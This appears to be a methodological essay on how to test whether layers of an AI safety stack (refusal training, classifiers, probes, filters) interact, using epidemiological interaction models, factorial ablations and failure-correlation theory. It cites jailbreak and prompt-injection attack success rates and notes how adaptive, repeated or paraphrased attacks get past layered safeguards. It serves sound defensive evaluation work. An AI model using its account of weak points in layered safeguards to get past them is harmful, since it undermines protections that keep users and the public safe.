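VanderWeele arranges the possible results for two factors along an "interaction continuum", which runs from synergy on both scales to cases where the combination reverses the separate effects. The continuum is easiest to see with weaker layers. Suppose 80% of attacks succeed with no protection, 60% with layer A alone and 50% with layer B alone. If the layers do not interact, the share of attacks that succeed against both together should be 30% on the additive scale and 37.5% on the multiplicative scale.

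| Attack success with both layers | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Below 0.30 | Synergy on both scales |
| 0.30 to 0.375 | Antagonism on the additive scale, synergy on the multiplicative scale |
| 0.375 to 0.50 | Antagonism on both scales, but each layer still helps |
| 0.50 to 0.60 | Adding A to B makes protection worse |
| 0.60 to 0.80 | Adding either layer to the other makes protection worse |
| Above 0.80 | The pair is worse than no protection |

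The two scales lead to opposite conclusions only in the second row. In the last three rows, at least one layer helps on its own but does harm when the other is present, which is called a crossover or qualitative interaction. At exactly 0.50, adding A to B has no effect, although A works alone. In the lecture *Interaction Analysis*, VanderWeele (2023) calls this a pure interaction.

No change of scale can remove a crossover interaction, because any sensible scale preserves the order of attack success rates and so can't turn an increase into a decrease. A change of scale can remove an interaction without a crossover. In the example of refusal training and the classifier, the interaction term is negative on the logarithmic scale and positive on the log-odds scale, so a suitable weighted average of the two scales would make it zero.

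Crossovers affect decisions even when the budget is unlimited. In a breast cancer trial that VanderWeele describes, women under 50 with low levels of progesterone receptors did better without the drug tamoxifen, while all the other groups did better with it, so doctors would not want to give it to everyone. Similarly, the guardrails in *NRT-Bench* lowered attack success for agents running on GPT-5.4-mini but raised it for agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5. If these differences are real, a developer should use the guardrails only with the first model.

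VanderWeele and Knol describe a simple test for a crossover between two groups. The researcher calculates a 90% confidence interval for the effect in each group. If one interval lies entirely above zero and the other entirely below it, the crossover is significant at the 5% level. A developer could apply this test to a layer's effect with and without another layer.

A difference between groups doesn't show what causes it. VanderWeele and Knol imagine a drug that works better in people with a certain hair colour because hair colour is associated with a gene. Dyeing someone's hair would not change the drug's effect. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also differ in many ways, so the comparison alone doesn't show which difference matters. Similarly, if a model tuned with refusal training also writes in a different style from the untuned one, the classifier may do better on it because of the style.

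### Sufficient causes

Another argument for the additive scale comes from a model Rothman published in 1976, in which a sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces the disease. Smoking might be part of one sufficient cause and asbestos part of another. If a third includes both, some people will develop lung cancer only if they smoke and are exposed to asbestos. In Rothman's model, this is synergism.

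If neither exposure ever prevents the disease, the interaction contrast equals the share of people who become ill only when they have both exposures, minus the share who would become ill with either exposure alone but stay healthy with neither. A positive contrast therefore shows that some people need both exposures to become ill.

For a safety stack, the exposures are missing layers. If an attack succeeds only when both layers are missing, either layer would stop it on its own. So Rothman's synergism between missing layers is duplication between the safeguards. An attack that succeeds when either layer is missing, but not when both are present, can be stopped only by the two layers together.

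The contrast of 0.15 in the invented example means that, per 1,000 attacks, duplicated attacks outnumber those that only the pair can stop by 150, provided that no layer ever helps an attack. If neither layer changes what the other receives or does, the pair can't stop an attack that both would miss separately, so there are exactly 150 duplicated attacks. Refusal training stops 400, the classifier stops 400, and the pair stops 400 + 400 − 150 = 650. Bliss independence predicts 200 duplicated attacks.

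If the exposures might sometimes prevent the disease, a positive contrast is not enough to show that some people become ill with both exposures but not with either one alone. VanderWeele and Knol show that a RERI above 1 is sufficient evidence of this. For diarrhoea in people infected with rotavirus and the parasite *Giardia*, RERI was 7.96 (95% interval 3.13 to 18.92), so the evidence was strong. The invented example has a RERI of exactly 1.0, so it fails this test. If a layer might sometimes help an attack, the four rates therefore can't prove that the safeguards duplicate each other at all.

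Exact additivity doesn't rule out synergism either. Pearce and Greenland consider two people, one who becomes ill from either exposure and one who becomes ill only from both. Each exposure alone makes one of them ill, and the combination makes both people ill, so the effects are additive. The rates would be the same if one person responded only to the first exposure and the other only to the second.

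Epidemiologists can't use the rates to distinguish these cases, because they can't observe the same person both as a smoker and as someone who has never smoked. A developer can run the same attack against all four versions of a system and, if the results are repeatable, see which layers stop it. Some combinations of rates can also reveal interference without results for individual attacks.

### What the scales reveal about mechanism

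Even evidence that some people develop a disease only with both exposures doesn't show that the exposures affect each other. VanderWeele and Knol describe a disease that develops in two independent stages, each with a 1% probability. One exposure raises the first probability to 2%, and another raises the second to 5%. The risk of disease is 0.01% with neither exposure, 0.02% with the first, 0.05% with the second and 0.10% with both.

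The effects multiply exactly, so their combined effect is much more than additive. RERI is 10 − 2 − 5 + 1 = 4, which passes the stricter test even though neither exposure changes what the other does. It is positive because some people pass each stage only when the relevant exposure is present.

Separate mechanisms can produce the opposite pattern. In an example from VanderWeele, two exposures cause a disease by different routes, and a third route requires neither. The risk is 0.5% with neither exposure, 2% with either one and 3.5% with both. These risks are exactly additive, but the combined risk is only 44% of the value expected on the multiplicative scale. A researcher who tested only that scale would report antagonism between two exposures that act separately.

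*Annual Research Review*, a paper on developmental disorders, likewise considers the multiplicative scale appropriate for studying mechanisms in which early risk factors create a vulnerable group and later factors act on it. It accepts the additive scale for public health. Layers in a stack often work in a similar sequence, which favours Bliss as the reference model.

Additivity is the better reference when layers cover different attacks. Suppose a developer tests 500 biology attacks and 500 cyberattacks, all of which succeed against the undefended model. One classifier stops 80% of the biology attacks and no cyberattacks, and a second stops 80% of the cyberattacks and no biology attacks. With either classifier alone, 600 attacks still succeed, and with both, 200 do.

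The additive scale predicts exactly 200. Bliss predicts 360, so it would indicate strong synergy between two classifiers that never respond to the same attack. If the developer analysed the two topics separately, the synergy would disappear, because only one classifier has an effect on each topic. Mixing different kinds of attack can therefore create an apparent interaction on the multiplicative scale.

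These examples start from a known mechanism and derive a pattern of rates. Inferring the mechanism from the pattern is much less reliable, because different mechanisms can produce the same pattern. A stack with additive rates may contain layers that cover different topics, or layers that overlap but also stop some attacks only in combination.

### Toxicology and epidemiology compared

Howard and Webster (2012), in *Contrasting Theories of Interaction in Epidemiology and Toxicology*, found that epidemiology and toxicology draw nearly opposite conclusions from the same thought experiment, the sham combination, in which the two agents are really two doses of one substance. The additive scale predicts that doubling the dose will double the added risk, so the substance will seem to interact with itself if its dose-response curve isn't a straight line.

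Epidemiologists who define interaction by departures from additivity have to accept this result. Toxicologists consider it absurd and use Loewe's rule for substances that act similarly. Howard and Webster describe an experiment on yeast cells with eight weak oestrogen-like chemicals, each at a dose that had little or no effect alone. The mixture had an effect about 20 times the sum of the separate effects. This is large synergy on the additive scale, but the effect matched Loewe's prediction.

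The same problem arises with the threshold of classifier B in the Loewe additivity example. The first half-point of false refusals lowers attack success by 0.75, so on the additive scale the second should lower it by another 0.75, which is impossible because attack success can't fall by more than 1 in total.

Toxicology and epidemiology agree more closely about substances that act independently. When two independent risks are small, the term ab in Bliss's formula, a + b − ab, is negligible, so the risks are almost additive. *Interaction as Departure from Additivity in Case-Control Studies* also links the additive scale for rare outcomes to this toxicological idea of independence. Pearce and Greenland report that a 1986 paper by Weinberg used a model from the same tradition, in which independent causes have additive effects on the rate at which disease occurs.

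In the Hammond data, independent action (Bliss) predicts a death rate within about 0.05 per 100,000 of the additive prediction. Bliss is nearly additive here but multiplicative for safeguards because the measured outcomes differ. It multiplies the probabilities of escaping each cause. For the workers, escaping means not dying of lung cancer, but the table reports deaths. For safeguards, an attack escapes when it gets past a layer, and the attack success rate measures these escapes.

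False refusals are more like lung cancer, because each layer adds to the risk of blocking a harmless request. When false refusals are rare, the combined rate for two independent layers is close to the sum of their separate rates. The same two layers can therefore be close to additive for false refusals and far from additive for attacks, even when they are independent for both.

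## Choosing the configurations and attacks to test

A developer designing an ablation study of a safety stack has to choose a reference model, the configurations of layers to compare, the attacks to run against them and the number of attempts each attacker gets. Any of these choices can change the verdict on the same pair of layers.

### Matching the data to the reference model

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a safety case can multiply the failure rates of refusal training and an output classifier. This is a question about Bliss independence, so the developer needs attack success rates with neither safeguard, with each alone, and with both, all at the settings the product will use. If the developer instead wants to know whether the classifier blocks enough attacks to justify its false refusals, a better reference is the best single layer with the same false refusal rate.

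| Reference model | Data needed for two layers |
|---|---|
| Best single layer, at equal cost | Attack success for the pair and for each layer alone, with thresholds adjusted so that all three have the same false refusal rate |
| Bliss independence, additivity or the logistic model | Attack success with neither layer, each layer alone and both, at fixed settings |
| Loewe additivity | Attack success for each layer alone over a range of thresholds, and at least one setting of the pair |

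The same layer may therefore need different thresholds for different reference models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set the thresholds of Anthropic's first input and output classifiers jointly, looking for the combination that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping the whole system's false refusals within fixed limits. To test Bliss independence on such a pair, a developer would switch off the output classifier and leave the input classifier's threshold unchanged. To compare the input classifier alone with the pair under the same limits on false refusals, the developer would make the input classifier stricter until it reached those limits.

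It is best to write down the reference model before running the tests, because testers may otherwise choose one that gives the verdict they want. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) fixed both the attacks and the hypotheses in advance. The results only partly supported one hypothesis, that two kinds of defence would cover separate threats. This would have been easy to play down if Maiorano had chosen the hypothesis after the tests.

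### Adding a layer first or removing it last

In the invented example of refusal training and an output classifier, adding the classifier to the undefended model lowers attack success by 40 percentage points, but removing it from the full stack raises attack success by only 25 points. Both tests change one layer at a time, and a developer could report either number as the classifier's contribution.

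*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reports a similar gap in its tests of defences for a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. A layer that filters the retrieved passages contributed 0.435 on its own but only 0.148 when a later layer was already checking the answers. The two layers overlap because the filter removes poisoned passages that the later layer would otherwise have to reject. The paper also describes another defence, RAGuard, whose document filter stopped every attack with or without a specially trained retriever. Removing the retriever from the full stack would therefore show no effect, even if it can stop some attacks when used alone.

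Counts of false refusals, like counts of blocked attacks, depend on which layer comes first. In the full chain in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, the input filter blocked 24 harmless prompts and the model refused another three. These counts don't show how many of the 24 the model would have refused anyway. In a separate run without the filter, the model refused only three harmless prompts, so the filter and the model had few false refusals in common. A developer should therefore run harmless requests as well as attacks through every configuration.

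If a layer rewrites requests instead of blocking them, the order of the layers can change the result. A filter may recognise an attack in its original wording but miss the rewritten version. The developer should therefore treat each order as a separate configuration.

### What it means to switch a layer off

*Deletion Is Not Substitution* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) shows that switching off the same layer in different ways can give very different results. The researchers studied Barbican, a gateway that checks an AI agent's calls to outside tools. Its early stages decide the clear cases and send borderline inputs to a neural classifier. In a test on 25,000 prompts, switching off this classifier changed between 12 and 674 decisions, depending on what the gateway did with the borderline inputs instead.

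They also left the classifier in place but fixed its output, so that it labeled every input harmful or every input harmless. This showed that its output could affect at most 152 decisions, all about attacks. The gateway blocks most borderline inputs regardless of the classifier's output. In normal operation, the classifier labeled 1,342 borderline inputs harmless, and the gateway released only 12 of them. Replacing the classifier with a much stronger one therefore made almost no difference.

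In a test of Bliss independence, turning a layer "off" should mean that it lets everything through while the rest of the system works as usual. This definition does not work for a cascade like Cunningham and colleagues', in which a first stage that uses little compute screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. If the first stage lets everything through, the stronger classifier receives nothing. If the first stage instead flags everything, the stronger classifier judges all traffic, so the test measures only that classifier. Counting the cascade as one layer is simpler, as with OpenAI's two-tier monitor.

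Few developers report these details. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reviewed 19 layered defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material an AI system reads. Sixteen of the evaluations measured components' contributions by removing or isolating them, but only one fully explained what happened to the inputs of a removed stage. They list only one evaluation as testing every subset of the defence's layers.

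### Full and fractional factorial designs

A full factorial design tests every combination of layers, so there are 4 configurations for two layers, 8 for three and 128 for seven. The table shows a full factorial for another invented stack, with layers X, Y and Z.

| Layers switched on | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.80 |
| X | 0.30 |
| Y | 0.40 |
| Z | 0.40 |
| X and Y | 0.10 |
| X and Z | 0.10 |
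| Y and Z | 0.05 |
| X, Y and Z | 0.04 |

With X off, Bliss independence predicts an attack success rate of 0.40 × 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.20 for Y and Z together. The measured rate is 0.05, so the pair is strongly synergistic. With X on, the prediction is 0.10 × 0.10 / 0.30, or about 0.033, and the measured rate is 0.04, so the same pair is mildly antagonistic. A developer who plans to release all three layers should give more weight to the test with X on.

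A developer who wants to test only pairs of layers does not need all 128 configurations of a seven-layer stack. Testing the pairs with the other layers off takes 29 configurations: one with no layers, seven with one layer and 21 with two. Testing them with the other layers on also takes 29: the full stack, seven with one layer missing and 21 with two missing.

A fractional factorial design tests a chosen subset of the possible configurations. For three layers, one half of the full set consists of the configuration with no layers and the three pairs. In this half, the average attack success rate is 0.425 without X and 0.10 with it, so X appears to lower attack success by 32.5 percentage points. The other half consists of the three single layers and the full stack, and there X appears to lower it by 23 points. The average effect over all eight configurations is 27.75 points. The two estimates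 differ because each half mixes the effect of X with the interaction between Y and Z, so neither half is suitable for measuring that interaction.

Testing only a fraction of the configurations works better for larger stacks. With five layers, testing a well-chosen half of the 32 configurations is enough to estimate each layer's individual effect and every pairwise interaction, provided that interactions among three or more layers are negligible. Whether they are negligible depends on the scale, because layers that are independent under Bliss still interact on the additive scale.

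Maiorano suggests fractional or Plackett–Burman designs for stacks with many defences. A Plackett–Burman design can estimate the separate effects of up to 11 layers from 12 configurations. However, interactions between pairs of layers distort these estimates, so the design is more useful for finding which layers matter than for testing synergy.

Testing every configuration may also take fewer runs than there are configurations. Consider a chatbot with an input filter, refusal training and an output classifier, where the filter and classifier can only block text. The developer can run all the attacks on the model with and without refusal training, then score every prompt with the filter and every answer with the classifier. These two runs are enough to calculate the attack success rates for all eight configurations, at any filter and classifier thresholds. The developer needs separate runs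 if a layer rewrites text, or if the attacker or an AI agent reacts to being blocked.

### Shapley values

Developers who want a single number for each layer's contribution can use Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. To compute them, developers add the layers one at a time in every possible order, record how much each layer lowers attack success, and average the results for each layer. In the two-layer example, the classifier lowers attack success by 40 points when added first and 25 when added second, so its Shapley value is 32.5. Refusal training has the same value, and the two values add up to the stack's total reduction of 65 points.

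A Shapley value divides credit among the layers but doesn't show whether they interact. The classifier would also have a value of 32.5 if the layers were additive and it lowered attack success by that amount whether it was added first or second.

The ranking of layers can also depend on the scale. In the three-layer example, the layers can be added in six orders. X lowers attack success by 50 points in the two orders where it comes first, by 30 in the two where it comes second and by 1 in the two where it comes last. Its Shapley value is therefore 27 points. Y and Z have values of 24.5 each, so X looks like the most valuable layer.

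If the developer instead averages the logarithms of the fractions let through, X lets through the equivalent of 42% of attacks, while Y and Z each let through 34%. X is now the least valuable layer. It cuts attack success by many percentage points when the rate is high but by little when the stack is already strong, and the logarithmic scale gives more weight to reductions from a low rate. With only two layers, the ranking would be the same on both scales, because the difference between their Shapley values equals the difference between their results when used alone.

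### Refusal training as a factor

In a factorial design, the models with and without refusal training should ideally start from the same base model and receive the same training except for the refusal examples. Even then, two training runs can differ by chance, so training several models of each kind would make the comparison more reliable.

A helpful-only model, like the one OpenAI used to test Astra's dangerous capabilities, comes close to the untuned version. But Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5 System Card* (2026) describes its helpful-only variant as having "reduced harmlessness training", so that variant may still have had some refusal training. Sharma and colleagues found that even helpful-only models occasionally refuse. The developer should therefore measure the attack success rate against such a model rather than assume it is 100%.

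Anthropic's 86% and 4.4% are both for a model with refusal training, although the company's later announcement calls the starting point "an unguarded model". If we count the two classifiers as one layer, these are two of the four rates needed to test for synergy between refusal training and the classifiers.

In the original paper, Sharma and colleagues removed attacks that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model before the test. One of the missing rates, attack success with neither safeguard, should therefore be close to 100%, although they may have judged answers differently when filtering the attacks. Assuming it was 100%, the pair would be synergistic under Bliss if the classifiers alone let through more than about 5.1% of attacks, and antagonistic if they let through less. Measuring that remaining rate requires running the classifiers on a model without refusal training.

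Sharma and colleagues also tested an earlier version of the system on prompts from people Anthropic had invited to attack it. About 16% of the prompts succeeded against a helpful-only model and about 14% against a model with harmlessness training. Adding an input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and also adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%.

These are four of the eight configurations for three layers, but they don't include all four needed to test any pair. To test the two classifiers for synergy with refusal training on, we would also need the rate with the output classifier on and the input classifier off. Under Bliss, the classifiers would be synergistic if that rate was above 3.5%.

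The order in which the researchers added the classifiers also affects how useful each one looks. The input classifier lowered attack success by 12 percentage points and the output classifier by only 1.5, but attack success was already down to 2% when they added the output classifier. Proportionally, the input classifier cut attack success by 86%, and the output classifier cut what remained by 75%.

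### A full stack with extra components

A set of four configurations can look complete and still lead to the wrong verdict if the full stack contains something the others lack. One example is Maiorano's study, which tests defences against five of the ten risks on a list by OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on software security. Maiorano counted signs of vulnerability, called findings, in four simple test systems.

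| Version | Defences | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | 40 |
| L1 | A filter for phrases typical of attacks | 25 |
| L2 | Usage limits: a cap on response length, a list of permitted models and a limit on requests per second | 6 |
| L3 | The phrase filter, the usage limits, a login requirement for tools and removal of passwords and personal data | 0 |

If we treat L3 as the combination of L1 and L2, Bliss independence predicts 40 × (25/40) × (6/40) = 3.75 findings. The measured number is zero, so the phrase filter and the usage limits appear synergistic.

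The six findings left in L2 all concerned tools that anyone could use without logging in. The phrase filter didn't prevent them either. L3 prevented them by requiring a login, which neither L1 nor L2 did. A stack with only the phrase filter and the usage limits would probably still have had six findings, which would make the pair antagonistic under Bliss.

Maiorano acknowledges that this design can't measure interactions, which would require a full factorial. The missing configuration has the phrase filter and usage limits but not the extra controls. The usage limits are three controls, but the developer can count them as one layer if every configuration uses either all three or none.

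Another version of the test put a real language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, behind the defences of L3. Together they blocked six of 60 attack prompts, the same number as the phrase filter alone. Gemini's own refusals may have added nothing, or the test may have missed refusals that Gemini worded differently, because Maiorano counted a prompt as blocked only if the response contained a fixed refusal message or an error code. Measuring Gemini's refusals separately would require testing it without the phrase filter, which Maiorano didn't do.

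### Results with and without safeguards in system cards

In 2026, Anthropic's system cards reported attack success both with and without additional safeguards. Its card for Claude Opus 5, for example, reports that 0.56% of prompt injection attempts in coding tasks succeeded against the model alone when it reasoned before answering, and 0.18% succeeded when probes checked the material it received from tools. The difference measures what the probes add to a trained model.

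The browser tests involve two additional layers, probes that check incoming material and a classifier that checks the actions the model tries to take. With reasoning on, 3.70% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 without these safeguards, and none succeeded with both. Anthropic says that the two layers "fail independently" because they act at different points. The published rates can't show whether this is true, because none was measured with only one layer on.

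Attack success rates with neither layer and with both are not enough to tell whether the layers act independently. On an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, the same two layers lowered attack success from 31.5% to 0.08%, so together they let through about 0.25% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Two independent layers that each let through 5% would give this result, but so would one layer that lets through 0.25% and another that stops none of the remaining attacks.

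The missing rate for probes alone would also be useful to customers. Anthropic notes that its Cowork product always uses the probes, even when the customer doesn't turn on the classifier. The company left this configuration out because it wanted to compare the model alone with the safest available version.

Readers also need to know which safeguards were active in a "with safeguards" result. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's May 2026 card for Opus 4.8 gave a browser attack success rate of 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The July card gives the same rate without safeguards but 0.08% with them, so the two cards probably tested different sets of safeguards. VentureBeat also reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covers prompt injection in only one setting and uses attacks that OpenAI already knew about.

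The malicious-use tests in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 can't serve as an ablation of the products' additional safeguards, because Anthropic ran the tests without them. The two products use the same model and differ only in their safeguards, but where the chapter on these tests gives separate results for each name, Fable had a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) and Mythos did not. A system prompt can be an effective layer. In longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model responded appropriately 60% of the time without one and 94% of the time on Anthropic's website with one.

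A classifier may also hand a request to a different model instead of blocking it. Anthropic's prompt injection tests for Fable 5.1 include a fallback to Opus 4.8. An attack that triggers the classifier can still succeed against the older model, so a calculation that assumes flagged requests are blocked would underestimate how often attacks succeed. In its Opus 5 card, Anthropic found that falling back to Opus 4.8 made the system slightly less aligned on some measures, because the older model scores worse on them.

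### Choosing the attacks

A developer can run one general set of attacks against every configuration, build attacks to beat each layer separately, or build them to beat the whole stack. These approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same layers. The figures in the table are invented, and all assume an attack success rate of 0.80 when there are no safeguards.

| Attacks | Refusal training alone | Classifier alone | Both | Bliss prediction | Verdict |
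|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General set | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.20 | Synergy |
| Half built to beat each layer | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.175 | 0.253 | Synergy |
| Built to beat the whole stack | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Antagonism |

A general set makes the configurations easy to compare, because the developer can see which layers stop each attack. Publishing these results lets others check the analysis. Alotaibi and Ahmed, for example, released their attack prompts and the outcome for each harmful goal. But the developer may learn little from a general set about attackers who adapt. Maiorano's phrase filter blocked 10% of 60 original prompts but only 2% of 300 paraphrases.

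Mixing attacks that target separate layers can create apparent synergy, as with the biology attacks and cyberattacks described earlier. In the second row of the table, the attacks built to beat refusal training get past it 70% of the time and past the classifier 20% of the time. These rates are reversed for the attacks built to beat the classifier. The layers are exactly independent within each half of the attacks, because 0.70 × 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.175, so the synergy comes only from pooling the halves.

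Attacks built to beat the whole stack tend to increase the overlap between the layers' failures. If neither layer changes what the other receives or does, an attack that gets past both would also get past either one alone. If the developer kept only attacks that had already beaten the stack, and they worked every time, all four rates would be 100% and the developer would learn nothing about the layers from the test.

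Attackers who adapt to a stack may also weaken their own attacks. Only about 16% of the prompts in Anthropic's red-teaming sample worked on a helpful-only model. Sharma and colleagues think this is because participants changed the meaning of their requests to get around the safeguards. An undefended success rate measured on a general set of attacks would therefore be too high for a test with these prompts.

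A layer can look better only because attackers have never targeted it. Anthropic warns in its Opus 5 card that Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on one prompt injection benchmark are not directly comparable with those of other models, because attackers had targeted Gemini in the competition that supplied the attacks. Sharma and colleagues give a similar warning about their improved classifiers, which they tested on attacks aimed at the earlier system. The old layers are at the same disadvantage if a developer collects attacks from users of an existing product and then uses them to test a new classifier alongside those layers.

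For a safety case, the most important figure is the success rate of attackers who can adapt to the full stack. In *STACK*, a study of safeguard pipelines, an attack designed for layered defences succeeded 71% of the time on a dataset where earlier attacks had a 0% success rate. To also measure what each layer contributes against adaptive attackers, a developer can give them the same time and resources to attack each configuration. The four rates then show how well each configuration withstands adaptive attackers, but they no longer show how the layers respond to the same attack.

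### Fixing the number of attempts

Attackers can usually try more than once, and the number of attempts affects the verdict. Suppose every attack works on the undefended model, and each of two independent layers lets through 10% of attempts. Together they let through 1%, as Bliss predicts. The table shows the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

| Attempts | Either layer alone | Both, if Bliss is applied to these totals | Both, actual |
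|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 17% | 5% |
| 20 | 88% | 77% | 18% |
| 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 63% |

An attacker who beats each layer alone on 10% of attempts will beat either one alone 88% of the time when given 20 attempts. Multiplying 0.88 by 0.88 gives a Bliss prediction of 77% for the pair, but the actual figure is 18%. A developer who used these totals would find strong synergy between two layers that do not interact. Applying Bliss to single attempts avoids this mistake. It gives a success rate of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 per attempt, and therefore 1 − (1 − 0.01)^20, or 18%, over 20 attempts.

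This calculation assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Anthropic's results for Opus 5 show that this assumption can be far from true. In tests where the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, attackers made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. With reasoning on and no additional safeguards, 0.54% of attempts succeeded. All the successes were in one scenario, whereas attackers would have succeeded at least once in about nine scenarios if the successes had been spread at random.

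Repeating the same prompt may not help an attacker, because a deterministic input filter that blocks it once will block it every time. A model that varies its answers, however, may eventually comply. A developer should therefore specify whether attackers repeat the same prompt, choose a new one or adapt to earlier responses.

The two ways of counting can also give different estimates of how much a safeguard helps. In the coding tests against Opus 4.8 without reasoning, probes cut the share of successful attempts by 76%, from 17.44% to 4.11%, but cut the number of scenarios with at least one success by only 32%, from 38 to 26 out of 40. For Claude Mythos 5, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of scenarios with a success rose from 8 to 11. The increase may well be due to chance, but a developer who reported only one measure could make the probes look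 either slightly helpful or harmful.

Repeated attempts can get an attack past safeguards. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, succeeded 17.8% of the time in a graphical interface without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

A test should allow as many attempts as real attackers could make. Anthropic points out that repeated attempts increase the chance of detection, so 200 attempts may be more than most attackers get. Account bans work by limiting attempts, so a test with one attempt per attack would not show their benefit. In the example of two independent layers, a ban that stopped attackers after five attempts instead of 20 would reduce their chance of success from 18% to 5%.

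The speed of the attempts matters too. When Maiorano sent requests in rapid bursts, the versions with usage limits blocked 98% to 100% of them. At fewer than five requests per second, the version with only usage limits blocked none.

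## Allowing for attacks that are hard for every layer

Two layers can fail on the same attacks without affecting each other. Suppose a developer tests two filters on 1,000 attacks, all of which succeed against the undefended model. Half the attacks are easy to stop, and each filter misses 10% of them. The other half are hard, and each filter misses 90%. The filters' misses are independent within each half.

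| Attacks | Each filter misses | Both filters miss |
|---|---|---|
| 500 easy | 50 | 5 |
| 500 hard | 450 | 405 |
| All 1,000 | 500 | 410 |

Each filter misses 50% of attacks overall, so Bliss independence predicts that 25% of attacks will get past both. The actual figure is 41%. A developer who looked only at the totals would report strong Bliss antagonism between two filters that do not interact.

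The totals are misleading because attacks that the first filter misses are more likely to be hard. Of the 500 attacks it misses, 450 are hard. The second filter therefore misses 82% of those 500, compared with 50% of all attacks.

### The covariance term

Let θ be the probability that a filter misses a particular attack, which is 0.1 for an easy attack and 0.9 for a hard one. The filters are independent on any given attack, so both miss it with probability θ². The overall share that both miss is the average of θ², which equals the square of the average plus the variance:

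share missed by both = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the Bliss prediction, 0.25. Every θ is 0.4 away from the mean of 0.5, so the variance is 0.4², or 0.16, and the total is 0.41. The variance measures shared difficulty, which is how much attacks vary in how hard they are for every layer to stop.

This result comes from research on redundant software, in which separate teams write versions of the same program in the hope that they will fail on different inputs. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that even independently written versions fail independently only if all inputs are equally likely to cause a failure. Independence therefore depends on whether the probability of failure varies between inputs, regardless of how high it is on average. In the example, if an attacker sent only hard attacks, the Bliss prediction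 would be exactly right, even though 81% of them would get past both filters.

Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how much variation in difficulty could matter for very reliable programs. They assumed that a single version fails on about two inputs in 10,000 and that most inputs cause no failures, while a few cause failures in up to 10% of versions. A majority vote among five versions would reduce the failure rate by more than five orders of magnitude if failures were independent, but by only about two with the assumed variation in difficulty.

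Knight and Leveson tested the idea with 27 versions of a program and a million test cases. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that simultaneous failures were far more common than independence would predict. Shared difficulty reduces the benefit of redundancy but does not necessarily remove it, since groups of three versions that decided by majority vote were still, on average, about ten times as reliable as single versions.

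Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions developed with different methods. Each method has its own θ for every input, and a covariance replaces the variance:

share missed by both = (mean of θ₁) × (mean of θ₂) + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂.

Covariance can be negative. If the second filter missed 90% of the attacks that are easy for the first and 10% of those that are hard for it, only 9% of attacks would get past both filters, below the 25% that Bliss predicts. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real system and concluded that developers have to measure dependence between versions.

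### Seven safeguards attacked separately

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this dependence for seven safeguards on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and the more cautious Llama-2-7B-chat. Their layers were:

- a filter for improbable text
- a filter for unusual tokens
- two probes that read the model's activations at different depths
- a guard model, which is a separate language model that classifies prompts and responses
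- a system prompt that encourages refusals
- a layer that runs several randomly altered copies of a prompt and follows the majority response

The study used 100 harmful goals. For each goal, an automated search built a separate attack against each layer by recombining sentences that frame the request. Each search ran three times. Because the attacks differed between layers, a correlation between two layers shows whether attackers can achieve the same goals against both, not whether the same prompt beats both.

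The search is partly random, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran it three times against the undefended model. On Vicuna, the results of pairs of these runs had an average correlation of 0.620. Since this much correlation can be expected without any safeguards, the correlation between two layers suggests a shared weakness only if it is higher than this.

No pair clearly did. The 15 pairs that didn't include the guard model had correlations from 0.488 to 0.646. Five were above 0.620, but all five were within the range of correlations between undefended runs, 0.564 to 0.658. Without the undefended runs for comparison, a correlation of 0.646 would have looked like good evidence that two safeguards shared a weakness.

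Much of the correlation came from differences between the goals. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how often attacks on each goal succeeded against the undefended model. Adjusting for this reduced the average correlation among the 15 pairs by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. In a statistical model fitted to all the results, differences between goals accounted for 83% of the correlation.

These percentages don't carry over to other systems. The same adjustment removed only 34% of the correlation on Llama-2, and 48% on Vicuna when an AI attacker rewrote its own prompts.

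The Llama-2 results also show why two undefended runs are not enough. The first two runs had a correlation of 0.504, and no pair of layers exceeded it. Adding a third run lowered the average correlation to 0.304, which eight pairs of layers exceeded. The attack succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 goals, so different results on a few goals could change the correlation substantially.

Sharing a random seed between two searches can cause a different problem. If neither layer affects the search, both searches produce the same attacks, so the layers appear to fail together. An earlier version of the study had this flaw, so its correlations differ from the current ones.

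### Layers that change nothing

The comparison provides little evidence about pairs of effective safeguards, because most layers barely affected the attacks. The search succeeded on 74% of goals against undefended Vicuna and on 65% to 75% against each layer except the guard model.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the same 800 attack prompts through every layer. The filter for improbable text and one of the probes blocked none of them, so their results had a correlation of 1 with each other and with the undefended model. Two layers that block nothing always fail on the same prompts, so this kind of test should include the undefended model for comparison.

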